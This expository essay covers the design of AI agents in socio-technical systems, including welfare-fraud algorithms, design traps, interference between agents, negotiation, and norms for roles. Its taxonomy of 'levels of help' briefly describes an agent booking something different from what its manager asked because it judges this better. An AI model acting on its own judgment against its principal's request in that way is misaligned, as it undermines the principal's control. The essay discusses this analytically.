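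Some invented numbers make the argument more concrete. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent and 80 are honest. The honest ones come equally from two groups of the same size, locals and immigrants, so the algorithm wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. Three agencies use it:

| | Officials' discretion | Appeals | Honest claimants penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | They clear 30 honest claims in each group | An independent body reverses 15 of the other 20 penalties | 5 |
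| Agency B | They must act on every flag | None | 80 |
| Agency C | They clear 30 honest locals but only 10 honest immigrants | None | 10 locals and 30 immigrants |

The algorithm makes the same errors in all three agencies, but agency B penalises sixteen times as many honest people as agency A, and agency C discriminates. Although the algorithm would meet a guarantee of equal error rates, agency C's decisions would not. Selbst and colleagues raise the same problem about courts, where a fairness guarantee for a risk score may fail because judges follow the score only some of the time.

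Research on child protection suggests that discretion can make a large difference. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, examined a tool that helps workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reported families to investigate. Where workers had a choice, they selected 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children for investigation. If the county had followed the tool alone, the figures would have been 67.9% and 50.0%. Discretion therefore reduced the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1.

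A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers chose the right families. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool on its own was more accurate than the workers, but corrected data from the county reversed that result, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. The workers were also not trying to predict the same outcome as the tool, so the tool's measure of accuracy may not be a fair way to judge them.

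*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence on outcomes, from a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others, and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated both groups at the same overall rate.

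The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to discuss things it left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically infeasible.

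As in agency C, discretion can also do harm. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale wants agencies to test how people use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate.

The evidence on appeals and political pressure comes mostly from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. An algorithm helped select them, but the parliamentary inquiry put much of the blame elsewhere. It found that administrative courts had known how devastating the policy was and failed to protect people, and that MPs and journalists had pushed for toughness. Recovered benefits also gave agencies a financial incentive to look for more fraud, "even where none existed".

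The inquiry could not measure how much each factor mattered, because it had no comparison country with the same algorithm and better courts. But the laws did not distinguish between fraud and honest mistakes, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped people who had made small mistakes, and might well have found more of these people.

Amsterdam later tried to make the algorithm itself fair. The city trained a model called Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training cases, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

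In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city stopped the pilot that November.

Caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model, so their use of the scores probably doesn't explain the reversal. The live applicants may have differed from the people in the training data, or the sample may have been too small. The Smart Check case is therefore good evidence that fairness in a test may not carry over to real use, but weak evidence about the effect of institutions.

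The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department promises staff will make all the decisions. In October the department had also said, in an answer published as the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. On Kudina and van de Poel's account, neither assurance is enough to establish fairness. Fairness also depends on how easily staff can close a review that the model started, and on what a claimant can do if staff get it wrong.

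### Five traps for designers

Selbst and colleagues describe five mistakes that designers make when they leave social context out of a technical problem. Their paper focuses on models that classify or score people. Agents also take actions, which makes some of these mistakes easier to make.

The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which a criterion such as fairness has to hold. The hospital might check that its booking agent puts emergencies first in the database and conclude that emergency patients will be treated first, but those patients will still wait if nobody on the ward reads the agent's messages. Chen and Metcalf describe a similar oversight with SepsisWatch, a tool that helps clinicians at Duke University Hospital detect sepsis. Its designers had planned around the authority of physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the tool and interpreting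 its output.

Choosing the right frame is harder for an agent than for a classifier. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that agents built on language models generate courses of action that did not exist before someone gave the agent a goal. The designer therefore can't list in advance everyone those actions will affect.

The portability trap is moving a design to a social context that it doesn't fit. Selbst and colleagues cite Madeleine Akrich's research on light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. If a second hospital adopts the booking agent, "urgent" may mean "today" there when it meant "within the hour" at the first. The agent's schedules would probably still look plausible, so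 the staff might not notice the mismatch for some time.

Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. The hospital could define fairness between surgeons as equal theatre hours. But a surgeon who accepts losing a slot to an emergency may object to losing it to a colleague who complained more loudly, even though the lost hours are the same. If the agent uses a language model, the hospital can tell it to be fair without giving a formula. The agent's decisions will still reflect some meaning of fairness, and the surgeons may never find out which.

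Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. But the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, objected that the whole experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could not answer that objection by adjusting error rates between groups.

The ripple effect trap is failing to foresee how a technology will change the behaviour and values of the people around it. Surgeons who learn that the booking agent makes room for urgent cases may start calling more of their cases urgent. If the agent adapts by giving the label less weight, surgeons have a reason to exaggerate further, and patients whose surgeons are honest will wait longer. This would be an example of the formative claim, because the agent and the surgeons would each change in response to the other. A pilot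 could detect this by comparing how often surgeons use the label before and after deployment.

The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no new technology. Chen and Metcalf give the example of an app that US lawmakers, hoping to reduce waste and fraud, imposed in 2016 on home health aides paid through Medicaid, a public insurance programme. The app tracked the aides' locations and made them log their activities. Much of their work could not be broken down into discrete tasks, and the aides felt burdened and watched. A company could now offer them an agent that fills in the log, which might save them time but would also make it easier to keep a log that perhaps nobody needs.

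Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. That check has to consider the faults of the existing process. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, said that going back was itself a decision, since the old process was biased too.

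### Where the designer can stop

Most of this advice is to consider more of an agent's surroundings, but it is not obvious where designers should stop. The booking agent depends on the nurses, who depend on the colleges that trained them and the taxes that pay their wages. Kroes and colleagues' rule is a partial answer. It includes anything that the system needs to perform its function and that somebody can design, so it can leave out people the system affects but does not need, such as an airport's neighbours.

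Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that including everything in the system boundary would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element. This is only a minimum, and a designer could meet it with the agent and one rule about its use. They also recommend stating which parts of the system a fairness evaluation covers, which is useful for anyone who has to rely on the evaluation.

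Kudina and van de Poel reply that designers often don't need to design the whole system. Even when a system is too complex for anyone to design, people can still design interventions in it. For example, no official can redesign a national benefits system alone, but a city can require its staff to telephone claimants before opening an investigation. Designing an intervention is more manageable, but even a small one can have distant effects, and the designer still has to decide how far to trace them.

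A usable test starts with one intervention and the result it is meant to achieve. For each person, rule or system that might matter, the designer can ask two questions:

1. Could it differ from what the design assumes, or react to the intervention, by enough to change the design? If not, leave it out.
2. Can the designer change it, or persuade someone else to? If so, design it together with the agent. If not, write it down as an assumption and monitor it.

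The booking agent's design should include ward shifts, because they affect which schedule is best and the hospital can change them. The number of emergencies also matters, but the hospital can't control it, so the designers assume a number and monitor whether it holds. Nursing colleges are important to the hospital, but no likely change in them would affect how it should set up the agent this year.

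Someone still has to do the work that a design leaves out. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) applies Tesler's law, a principle of interaction design, to generative AI. According to this law, every system has some complexity that designers can move but not eliminate, so the question is who has to deal with it. At Duke, largely the nurses and technicians dealt with it. A designer should therefore also ask who will do this work and whether they have the time and authority to do it.

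The test's main weakness is that designers can only ask about things they have thought of. SepsisWatch's designers might have answered both questions carefully and still missed the nurses. Consulting the people affected helps. Amsterdam, for example, removed age and several other variables from Smart Check after hearing from the Participation Council. Selbst and colleagues warn that where too little is known about a setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. In such cases, they advise studying the likely effects before introducing the technology, especially if the stakes are high.

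Designers can also reduce what they have to consider by limiting what the agent can do. A booking agent that can only write to the theatre database will affect fewer people directly than one that can also email patients and order supplies. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends enforcing many important guarantees with small, trusted mechanisms around the part of the agent that generates its plans. Such a mechanism could block all emails to patients, but then someone at the hospital would have to tell them when the agent had moved their operations.

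## Interference and dependence: when agents' goals affect one another

An agent with few permissions can still affect people it never deals with. A booking agent that can only write to the operating theatre database takes up hours that another surgeon may have wanted. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) starts from such effects to explain how cooperation, competition and organisations arise among agents that each pursue their own goals. The two basic relations are interference and dependence, which exist before any agent intends anything towards another.

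In a later restatement, *Healing Social Sciences' Psycho-phobia* (2015), Castelfranchi argues that agents communicate because they already act in a shared world, where they affect and need each other, and he rejects the idea that communication is what makes them social. Two hospitals' booking agents that compete for the same visiting surgeon are therefore socially related even if neither knows the other exists.

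### Interference, dependence and what agents build on them

Interference is the effect of one agent's action on another agent's ability to reach its goal. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) calls interference positive when the action helps and negative when it hinders. If the booking agent cancels an operation, it helps a surgeon waiting for a free theatre and hinders the patient who has lost the slot. Only something with a goal can be helped or hindered, although the goal can be as simple as a plant's. In Castelfranchi's example, people can exploit the sun but cannot help it, because it has no goal.

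Dependence is an agent's need for another's action or resource in order to reach its own goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi define it as a lack of power on one side that matches a power on the other. Leaving out context and time, agent *i* depends on agent *j* for goal *g* when

Dep(*i*, *j*, *g*) = ¬Pow(*i*, *g*) ∧ Pow(*j*, *g*),

where Pow(*i*, *g*) means that *i* has the ability and the resources to achieve *g*. The booking agent cannot produce a hip implant and a supplier can, so the agent depends on the supplier whether or not anyone has noticed. If two suppliers stock the implant, the agent needs only one of them and each has less hold over it. If the operation needs both an implant and an anaesthetist, the lack of either will stop it.

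An agent can also be wrong about its dependence, and it bargains according to what it believes. A booking agent that has never heard of the second supplier will bargain as if it had no alternative. Its actual dependence still determines whether the deal gets it what it needs.

Goal delegation means including another agent's action in one's own plan. Castelfranchi's simplest case is a hunter who aims ahead of a flying bird, counting on it to keep its course. A fisherman goes further by using bait to make the fish bite. In the strongest form, the other agent knows about the plan and agrees to its part, as when a supplier's agent accepts an order.

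It sounds odd to say that the hunter delegates to the bird, because delegation normally means giving someone a duty, and the bird has none. Only the agreed form of delegation creates a commitment, but the broad definition helps a designer notice when a plan relies on people who never agreed to it. A booking agent that leaves ten minutes between operations relies on the porters to hurry, even if nobody has asked them to.

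Goal adoption means taking on a goal because another agent has it. In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard discuss an experiment in which an adult tried to put magazines into a closed cabinet and infants opened the doors. They point out that the adult may only have been pretending. The infants' help depended on what they thought the adult was trying to do, just as an AI agent's help depends on what it infers its principal wants.

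An agent can adopt another's goal without being kind. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, distinguishes altruistic adoption from adoption for private gain and from cooperative adoption, in which both parties want the same result. A farmer who feeds chickens in order to eat them later has adopted their goal of getting food, but only for private gain.

An action is weakly social if it relies on beliefs about another agent's mind or actions, and strongly social if it also aims to change that agent's mind or actions. For example, slowing down because an oncoming driver seems determined to go first is weakly social, while flashing the headlights to persuade the other driver to go first is strongly social. Stepping around a person in a corridor exactly as one would step around a swinging door is not social in either sense.

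On this account, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an action is social. Closing a door is social if it is done to stop people looking in, but not if it is done to keep out the wind. The distinction is hard to apply to AI agents because we cannot easily establish what they believe. A researcher could vary only the information an agent receives about the other party's intentions and see whether the agent acts differently. If it never did, there would be little reason to call its actions even weakly social. Interference and dependence are easier to identify because we need to know only the agents' goals, their abilities and the effects of their actions.

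### Three goals that can come apart

An agent's own goal is the result that steers its behaviour. Castelfranchi describes it as an internal representation against which the agent repeatedly checks what its actions have achieved. Its principal may want something else. The wider system also has a purpose, such as treating all the patients in a region, which may not be the goal of any single participant. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) uses the term "function" for an end that an agent's behaviour serves without the agent representing it. A function can arise without a designer, but people usually choose a system's purpose and may argue about it.

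The agent's goal differs from the principal's when the agent pursues a poor measure of what the principal wants, such as theatre hours filled. Make-work in the mines arose for a similar reason.

An agent's efforts to help can also open this gap. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish several levels of help. Suppose the theatre manager asks the booking agent for a hip operation on Tuesday:

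- Literal help: the agent books Tuesday.
- Overhelp: it books Tuesday and also reserves a recovery bed.
- Critical help: it gets the operation done but changes the plan, perhaps by booking another theatre because the usual one is closed.
- Hyper-critical help: it books physiotherapy instead, because it judges that this would serve an interest the manager had overlooked.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes "collaborative conflicts" because they come from the agent's willingness to help. An agent that gives only literal help would avoid most of them, but it would also carry out requests that defeat the manager's purpose. The manager often has to leave details open because only the agent has up-to-date information. Giving the agent more discretion makes it more likely to do something the manager did not expect.

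The principal's goal can also conflict with the system's purpose. Suppose two hospitals share a regional blood bank, and each has an agent that reserves extra blood in case of a shortage. Each agent does exactly what its hospital wants, but some of the blood expires unused while a third hospital cancels operations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* argues more generally that effects that are good for the parts need not be good for the whole, and it judges the whole by the goal of the socio-technical system. This standard is hard to apply where people disagree about the goal, as they do about the goal of an airport. If they agree on a measure, such as travel time, they can calculate how much worse the outcome is when each agent faithfully serves its own principal.

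### Two roads

A standard example of such a calculation goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers can choose between two roads to the same town. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60*x* minutes when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and 30 minutes if half do. Each driver has an agent that faithfully minimises that driver's travel time.

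As long as anyone is on the fixed road, the variable road is quicker. The agents therefore keep switching until every driver is on the variable road, and everyone takes 60 minutes. The average time for any split is

*T*(*x*) = 60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* · *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²).

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when *x* = ½. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half take 60, so nobody is slower than before. If they swapped roads every day, each driver would average 45 minutes.

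The agents don't reach this split because of interference. An extra driver on the variable road delays everyone already there by a tiny amount, and these delays add up to 60*x* minutes, or 30 at the best split. Each agent ignores these delays because they affect other agents' principals. A toll worth 30 minutes makes the agents take them into account. Driving on the variable road is then equivalent to spending 60*x* + 30 minutes, which equals the fixed road's 60 when *x* = ½.

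The toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the variable road spend 30 minutes and pay the equivalent of another 30 minutes, while the others still spend 60 minutes. Whoever collects the toll gets the whole gain. If the collector shares the revenue equally among all the drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes and everyone's net cost falls to 45 minutes. This assumes that all drivers value their time equally.

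The example proves that faithful agents can leave everyone worse off than they could be. Making the agents more faithful would not help, because they already do what their principals want. But the example doesn't prove that faithful agents usually cause such losses. If the variable road took only 30*x* minutes, the same agents would send everyone down it, and that would be the best possible result. It also doesn't prove that agents are to blame for the congestion, since well-informed drivers choosing for themselves would end up on the same road.

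Agents can make trips longer, however, if habit had kept drivers on different roads. Suppose 30% of drivers always take the fixed road out of habit. The others take only 42 minutes on the variable road, and the average is 47.4. If the habitual drivers then get agents, they also switch to the variable road and everyone takes 60 minutes. The new users save no time, and the others each lose 18 minutes. *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, by Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, addresses a related problem among artificial agents that disturb one another in a shared environment. It reports that "traditional action", which broadly means following custom instead of working out the best move each time, can make such agents less volatile.

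People sometimes find the better split without a toll. *How individuals learn to take turns* reports 24 experiments in which two people repeatedly chose between a freeway and a side road. Both did best overall if only one used the freeway at a time, but in any single round each had a reason to choose it. Lasting cooperation emerged in 17 of the 24 pairs, though one pair settled into steady alternation only after about 220 of its 300 rounds. An agent that always minimised its current travel time would never give up the freeway, so it would never start alternating. Taking turns is also much easier for two people who meet repeatedly than for a city of strangers.

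### When a machine takes over giving way

Drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road can take turns giving way. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested what happens to this habit when the cars help to avoid collisions, in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They recruited 300 people online and paired them up. In each of ten rounds, the two people in a pair remotely drove small robotic cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Faster drivers earned more, up to $1.50 a round. A driver who left the road to give way lost 75% of their speed.

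Some cars had no assistance. Others braked automatically before an obstacle, swerved automatically at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
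| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

When paired drivers exchanged no messages, one gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds without driving assistance. That share rose to 48.6% with automatic braking and fell to 4.7% with automatic steering. Automatic steering also reduced collisions, which occurred in 10.7% of unassisted rounds.

The incentives explain much of this. Suppose a clear run is worth 10, giving way reduces that by 4, and an automatic swerve reduces it by 3. Without assistance, two drivers who both go straight crash and get nothing, so a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by giving way, which earns 6. If the drivers take turns giving way, they average 8 each. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight get 7 each. Going straight is now better than giving way whatever the other driver does,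 so both get 7 instead of the 8 they would average by taking turns.

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of assistance to human agency, since braking gave drivers more time to decide while steering took the decision away from them. But the change in incentives could produce the same result on its own. The cars with both kinds of assistance help separate these explanations, because in them going straight had a worse payoff than giving way. Without messages, drivers of these cars again gave way about as much as they did with braking alone, which suggests that incentives mattered. But messages did not increase turn-taking as they had with braking alone, so immediate payoffs probably don't explain the whole difference.

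Each combination of assistance and messaging had only 15 pairs, or 150 rounds. The 24.7% in the table is therefore 37 rounds, and a few cooperative pairs could account for much of it. The absence of turn-taking in all 300 rounds with automatic steering is harder to dismiss. Yasseri and colleagues' evidence for the after-effects of driving assistance comes from a supplementary experiment in which pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. Five rounds are enough to show that the damage to reciprocity continues after the steering is turned off, but too few to show how long it lasts.

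Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, ran a related experiment with 240 people in 120 pairs. They varied whether the cars were real or virtual, whether they had automatic steering, and whether drivers could send messages. Drivers of real cars had fewer conflicts and did more to accommodate each other, but this advantage shrank when the cars steered themselves. Automatic steering still improved drivers' performance, so it can help people do better than they would unaided while discouraging the turn-taking that could have helped them more.

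The steering followed a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent might learn to take turns itself. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) takes this approach with a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle both want to cross an intersection first. The game rewarded players for going first and penalized them for changing speed or colliding. The study recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people, extracted the norms behind successful crossings, and used the human results as a baseline for judging language models. It reports that learning such norms makes AI more compatible with people. The pairings were chosen to limit learning from repeated play, so the game tests how well strangers accommodate each other more than whether a pair can build reciprocity.

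### Agents that act for rival principals

In the 2023 driving experiment, both cars in a pair had the same assistance, and both drivers knew it. Agents that bargain for different principals usually know less about each other, and their principals may want opposite things. The kind of dependence between them then partly determines the outcome.

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish reciprocal dependence, in which two agents need each other for different goals, from mutual dependence, in which they need each other for the same goal. A hospital and its supplier are reciprocally dependent, because the hospital wants an implant and the supplier wants money. Two surgeons performing one operation are mutually dependent. According to Castelfranchi, an agent in a pure exchange has an interest in taking the benefit without returning it, and little reason to reveal its difficulties. An agent that cheated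 a partner who shares its goal would undermine that goal. Contracts and the prospect of future business reduce the temptation to cheat in an exchange, but the agents still have different goals.

In an invented example, a hospital's agent may pay a supplier's agent up to £900 for an implant that costs the supplier £600. A sale creates £300 of value, which the price divides between the two sides. Delivery is normally on Thursday. Delivery on Monday would be worth £300 more to the hospital and would cost the supplier £100 more, so it would add £200 of value. But the hospital's agent may hide that Monday matters, because revealing it would let the supplier's agent charge almost £300 extra. The two may then settle on Thursday and lose the £200. In that case the patient, who is neither agent's principal, waits three more days, even though both agents have bargained as their principals would want.

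How a principal states its goals also affects the result. Castelfranchi separates goals that an agent can achieve by degrees from those that are all or nothing, and notes that negotiation becomes impossible when conflicting goals are non-negotiable. An agent can achieve a low price by degrees, but if the hospital instead gives its agent a strict price limit, a fixed delivery day and a single acceptable brand, the agent may have nothing left to concede.

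A helpful agent is useful because it readily adopts goals from requests, but this is another weakness in negotiations, where the other side also makes requests. If the hospital's agent starts to adopt the supplier's goals as well, the hospital will be worse off. An agent that adopts only its principal's goals avoids this problem but will ignore the waiting patient unless the hospital has told it to consider the patient. The designer has to decide whose goals the agent may adopt, and which limits it must respect no matter whom it represents.

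### Four ways to reduce the harm

A designer can try to reduce harmful interference by changing the agent's goal, its information, the rules or the physical set-up.

Changing the goal is enough when an agent is pursuing the wrong measure for its own principal. For example, the hospital can stop rewarding its booking agent for filled hours. Changing goals can also work when one organisation controls most of the agents that interfere with each other, such as a hospital that runs several booking agents.

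Having agents pursue a shared goal works less well among independent principals. On the two roads, agents that minimised everyone's total time would produce the best split, but drivers sent down the fixed road would take twice as long as the others and might well switch their agents off. If only 20% of drivers had such agents, those drivers would still take 60 minutes, while everyone else's time would fall to 48 minutes.

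Better information is enough when the parties' goals are compatible and they interfere with each other only because they lack information. For example, two agents that keep booking the same anaesthetist may just need to see each other's calendars. Information does not help on the two roads, where the agents already know the travel times, and it did harm when the habitual drivers acquired it. In the driving experiment, messages helped people take turns when they steered for themselves but made no difference when the cars steered.

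Rules are better suited to independent principals whose interests conflict, because they can change what is best for each principal without changing whom the agent serves. The toll does this. Letting half the drivers use the variable road on even dates and the other half on odd dates would also do this, and would give everyone an average of 45 minutes without collecting money. In the implant negotiation, a rule could require suppliers to quote a price for every delivery day before they learn which day the hospital wants, so that the hospital could choose Monday without first revealing its urgency.

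A rule is enough only if somebody has the authority to impose it and can tell whether agents comply. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for checking a delegated task: the principal checks it, the agent checks itself, a third party checks it, or nobody does. Between rivals, an agent's check on itself does little to reassure the other side, so a third party is often the better choice. Those who lose from the rule also need a reason to accept it, which is why the toll revenue matters.

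Changing the physical set-up is enough when it removes the competition for a scarce resource. If engineers doubled the variable road's capacity, it would take at most 30 minutes even with every driver on it, and faithful agents would need no toll. A smaller improvement may not shorten anyone's journey. With 50% more traffic than in the original example, drivers would use both roads, and each would take an hour. Widening the variable road by a fifth would attract more drivers until it took an hour again.

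Physical changes can also remove people's reasons to accommodate each other, as automatic steering did. A hospital that gave every surgeon a reserve operating theatre might prevent booking clashes, but surgeons might then stop telling each other when they had theatre time to spare. Automatic braking was a physical change too, but drivers still had to decide who would give way, and they gave way more often than before.

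## Norms and roles: turning people's values into rules for agents

A toll or a booking rule can reduce the harm agents do to one another, but somebody first has to decide what the rule should achieve. Chopra and Singh turn the values of the people involved into norms for the roles in a system. They also ask whether the system is ethical before asking whether an agent in it acted ethically.

### Judging the system before the agent

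Chopra and Singh's example is Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting the family starve when he could prevent it, so Valjean does wrong whatever he chooses. They decline to judge him and instead blame French society, as Hugo describes it, for leaving him without an acceptable choice.

It is useful for a designer to ask how to prevent a dilemma, not only how an agent should resolve it. Poor relief would remove Valjean's choice between theft and starvation, whereas a better theory of how to make that choice would do little for him. Similarly, a hospital might do more good by keeping an operating theatre in reserve than by spending months deciding whether its booking agent should cancel a cancer operation or a heart operation when a theatre closes unexpectedly. Chopra and Singh point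 out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and leave their phones alone, rather than teaching grand ethical dilemmas.

They define a socio-technical system as ethical at a given time, from the point of view of a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. A system with admirable rules can therefore be unethical. The same system can be ethical by the hospital's values but unethical by its patients', and it can become unethical without any change to its rules.

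However, blaming only society leaves out the individual's choice. Valjean still has to decide whether to take the bread, and learning that society is at fault doesn't help him decide. It also doesn't distinguish him from a man in the same position who robs another starving family. An AI agent faces the same difficulty whenever its rules conflict, because it still has to either act or wait.

Individual choices can also reveal that a system is failing. If everyone in Valjean's position obeyed the law and starved, the courts would see fewer thefts and might conclude that the system was working. Chopra and Singh leave agents free to break norms and regard deviation as necessary for moral progress, but they offer little guidance on when an agent should deviate. A designer can reasonably start with the system, but must still decide what the agent should do when the system fails.

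### From values to norms

The scheme begins with stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in the system. For driverless cars, Chopra and Singh include owners, passengers, the public, insurers, manufacturers and regulators. These stakeholders care about values such as safety, privacy and speed. Such values are too general to determine particular rules, so the stakeholders have to deliberate about which norms would serve them. To protect privacy, for example, they might adopt a norm that lets the manufacturer record how a car operates but forbids it to share the data without the owner's consent.

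The norms apply to roles, such as owner or manufacturer. Singh describes a role by the qualifications someone needs to hold it, the privileges it gives and the liabilities it imposes. A hospital that defines the role of theatre scheduler this way can keep the same norms when it replaces its booking agent with a newer model, or with a human for the night. It may require different qualifications of each, such as a test for the model and a training course for the human.

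Outcomes, or what happens in practice, can conflict with the stakeholders' values even if everyone follows the norms. A car manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements at them, which would threaten their privacy although no norm in the example forbids it.

Governance is the stakeholders' continuing work of keeping values, norms and outcomes in line. Chopra and Singh divide it into three activities:

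- Design: the stakeholders check whether the proposed norms would satisfy everyone's values, and whether they have left anyone out.
- Enactment: they check whether the participants behaved as the norms require.
- Adaptation: they revise the norms in response to outcomes or to changes in their values.

Suppose a lender's algorithm uses no racial criterion but still rejects creditworthy Black applicants, and a regulator finds that the lender has broken no rule. In Chopra and Singh's version of this case, governance includes changing norms as well as checking compliance, so the regulator can close the loophole and require lenders to monitor their outcomes and report them every quarter. The lender then has to change its algorithm or risk breaking the new norm.

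The loop depends on somebody collecting the outcomes. If nobody compares rejected applicants with accepted ones, the stakeholders have no reason to adapt anything.

### Four kinds of norm

Chopra and Singh build their norms from commitments, authorisations, prohibitions and powers. Singh had earlier defined these four precisely, along with a fifth kind, the sanction, which states what happens to someone who breaks another norm. Each norm connects two parties within an organisation, and has a condition *p* and a result *q*. The table gives an example of each kind for the booking agent in its role as scheduler.

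| Kind | Norm | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The scheduler commits to the ward that if it moves an operation (*p*), it will tell the ward within ten minutes (*q*). | *p* without *q*: the ward hears nothing. |
| Authorisation | The theatre manager authorises the scheduler to move a planned operation (*q*) if an emergency patient needs the theatre (*p*). | *q* without *p*: the scheduler moves the operation although there is no emergency. |
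| Prohibition | If a patient has already had one postponement and the manager has not approved another (*p*), the hospital forbids the scheduler to postpone the operation again (*q*). | *p* and *q* together: the scheduler postpones it anyway. |
| Power | If a theatre is free (*p*), the hospital empowers the scheduler to book it (*q*) by entering the operation in the database. | *p* holds and the scheduler makes the entry, but no booking results. |

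Singh defines a power as the ability to change the norms between people. When the scheduler books a theatre, the surgeon gains a right to use it and other surgeons lose theirs. The breach in the last row occurs when the hospital fails to honour a booking that the scheduler was entitled to make, so the scheduler is not at fault.

An agent can have the power to do something it is forbidden to do. Singh's example is a system administrator who can admit people to an organisation by creating accounts for them, but is forbidden to do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates an account anyway, the person still becomes a member, although the organisation may later revoke the account and punish the administrator. Likewise, if the booking agent wrongly postpones an operation a second time, the theatre still becomes free and another surgeon may take it. Ordinary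 software permissions cannot express the difference between having a power and being allowed to use it, since they either let the agent postpone the operation or prevent it from doing so.

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes using such norms in teams of human and AI programmers. The programmers would make explicit commitments to each other in a form that both people and machines can read. Each AI programmer would have a component that checks its work against the norms, such as a ban on submitting code that leaks private data.

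Language models make part of this tradition harder to apply. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that older research on norms for software agents assumed the researchers had built the mechanism for handling norms themselves. With a language model, researchers may not know what the mechanism is. Singh's definitions still work fairly well because they refer to events outside the agent. The hospital can establish that the ward received no message without knowing why the agent failed to send one. But it can't assume that the threat of a sanction will influence a language model, and would have to test this.

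### Whether to make a breach impossible

Under regulation, an agent can break a norm but has to answer for it, while regimentation makes breaking the norm impossible. Singh's design uses regimentation inside the system, where software controls access, and prohibitions backed by sanctions outside it. For example, the hospital's database can reject a double booking, but it can't stop a supplier's agent from passing delivery data to a competitor, so the hospital needs a penalty for that. This division depends on what software can prevent, but even where software could prevent a breach, the hospital still has to decide whether it should.

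Chopra and Singh describe a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription. The patient's heart stops, the nurse gives the drug anyway, and the patient may survive because of it. If the hospital had kept the drug in a cabinet that opened only for a valid prescription, the nurse could not have given it. *Governing Governance* (2017) raises the same objection to making rules impossible to break, using the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency.

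Hospital software already offers both approaches. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which usually requires the user only to acknowledge a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks a potentially dangerous order.

Rules that can be broken carry risks too. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override even important ones. A doctor who has dismissed thirty trivial warnings in a morning may also dismiss one about two drugs that should never be taken together, and the patient may be poisoned.

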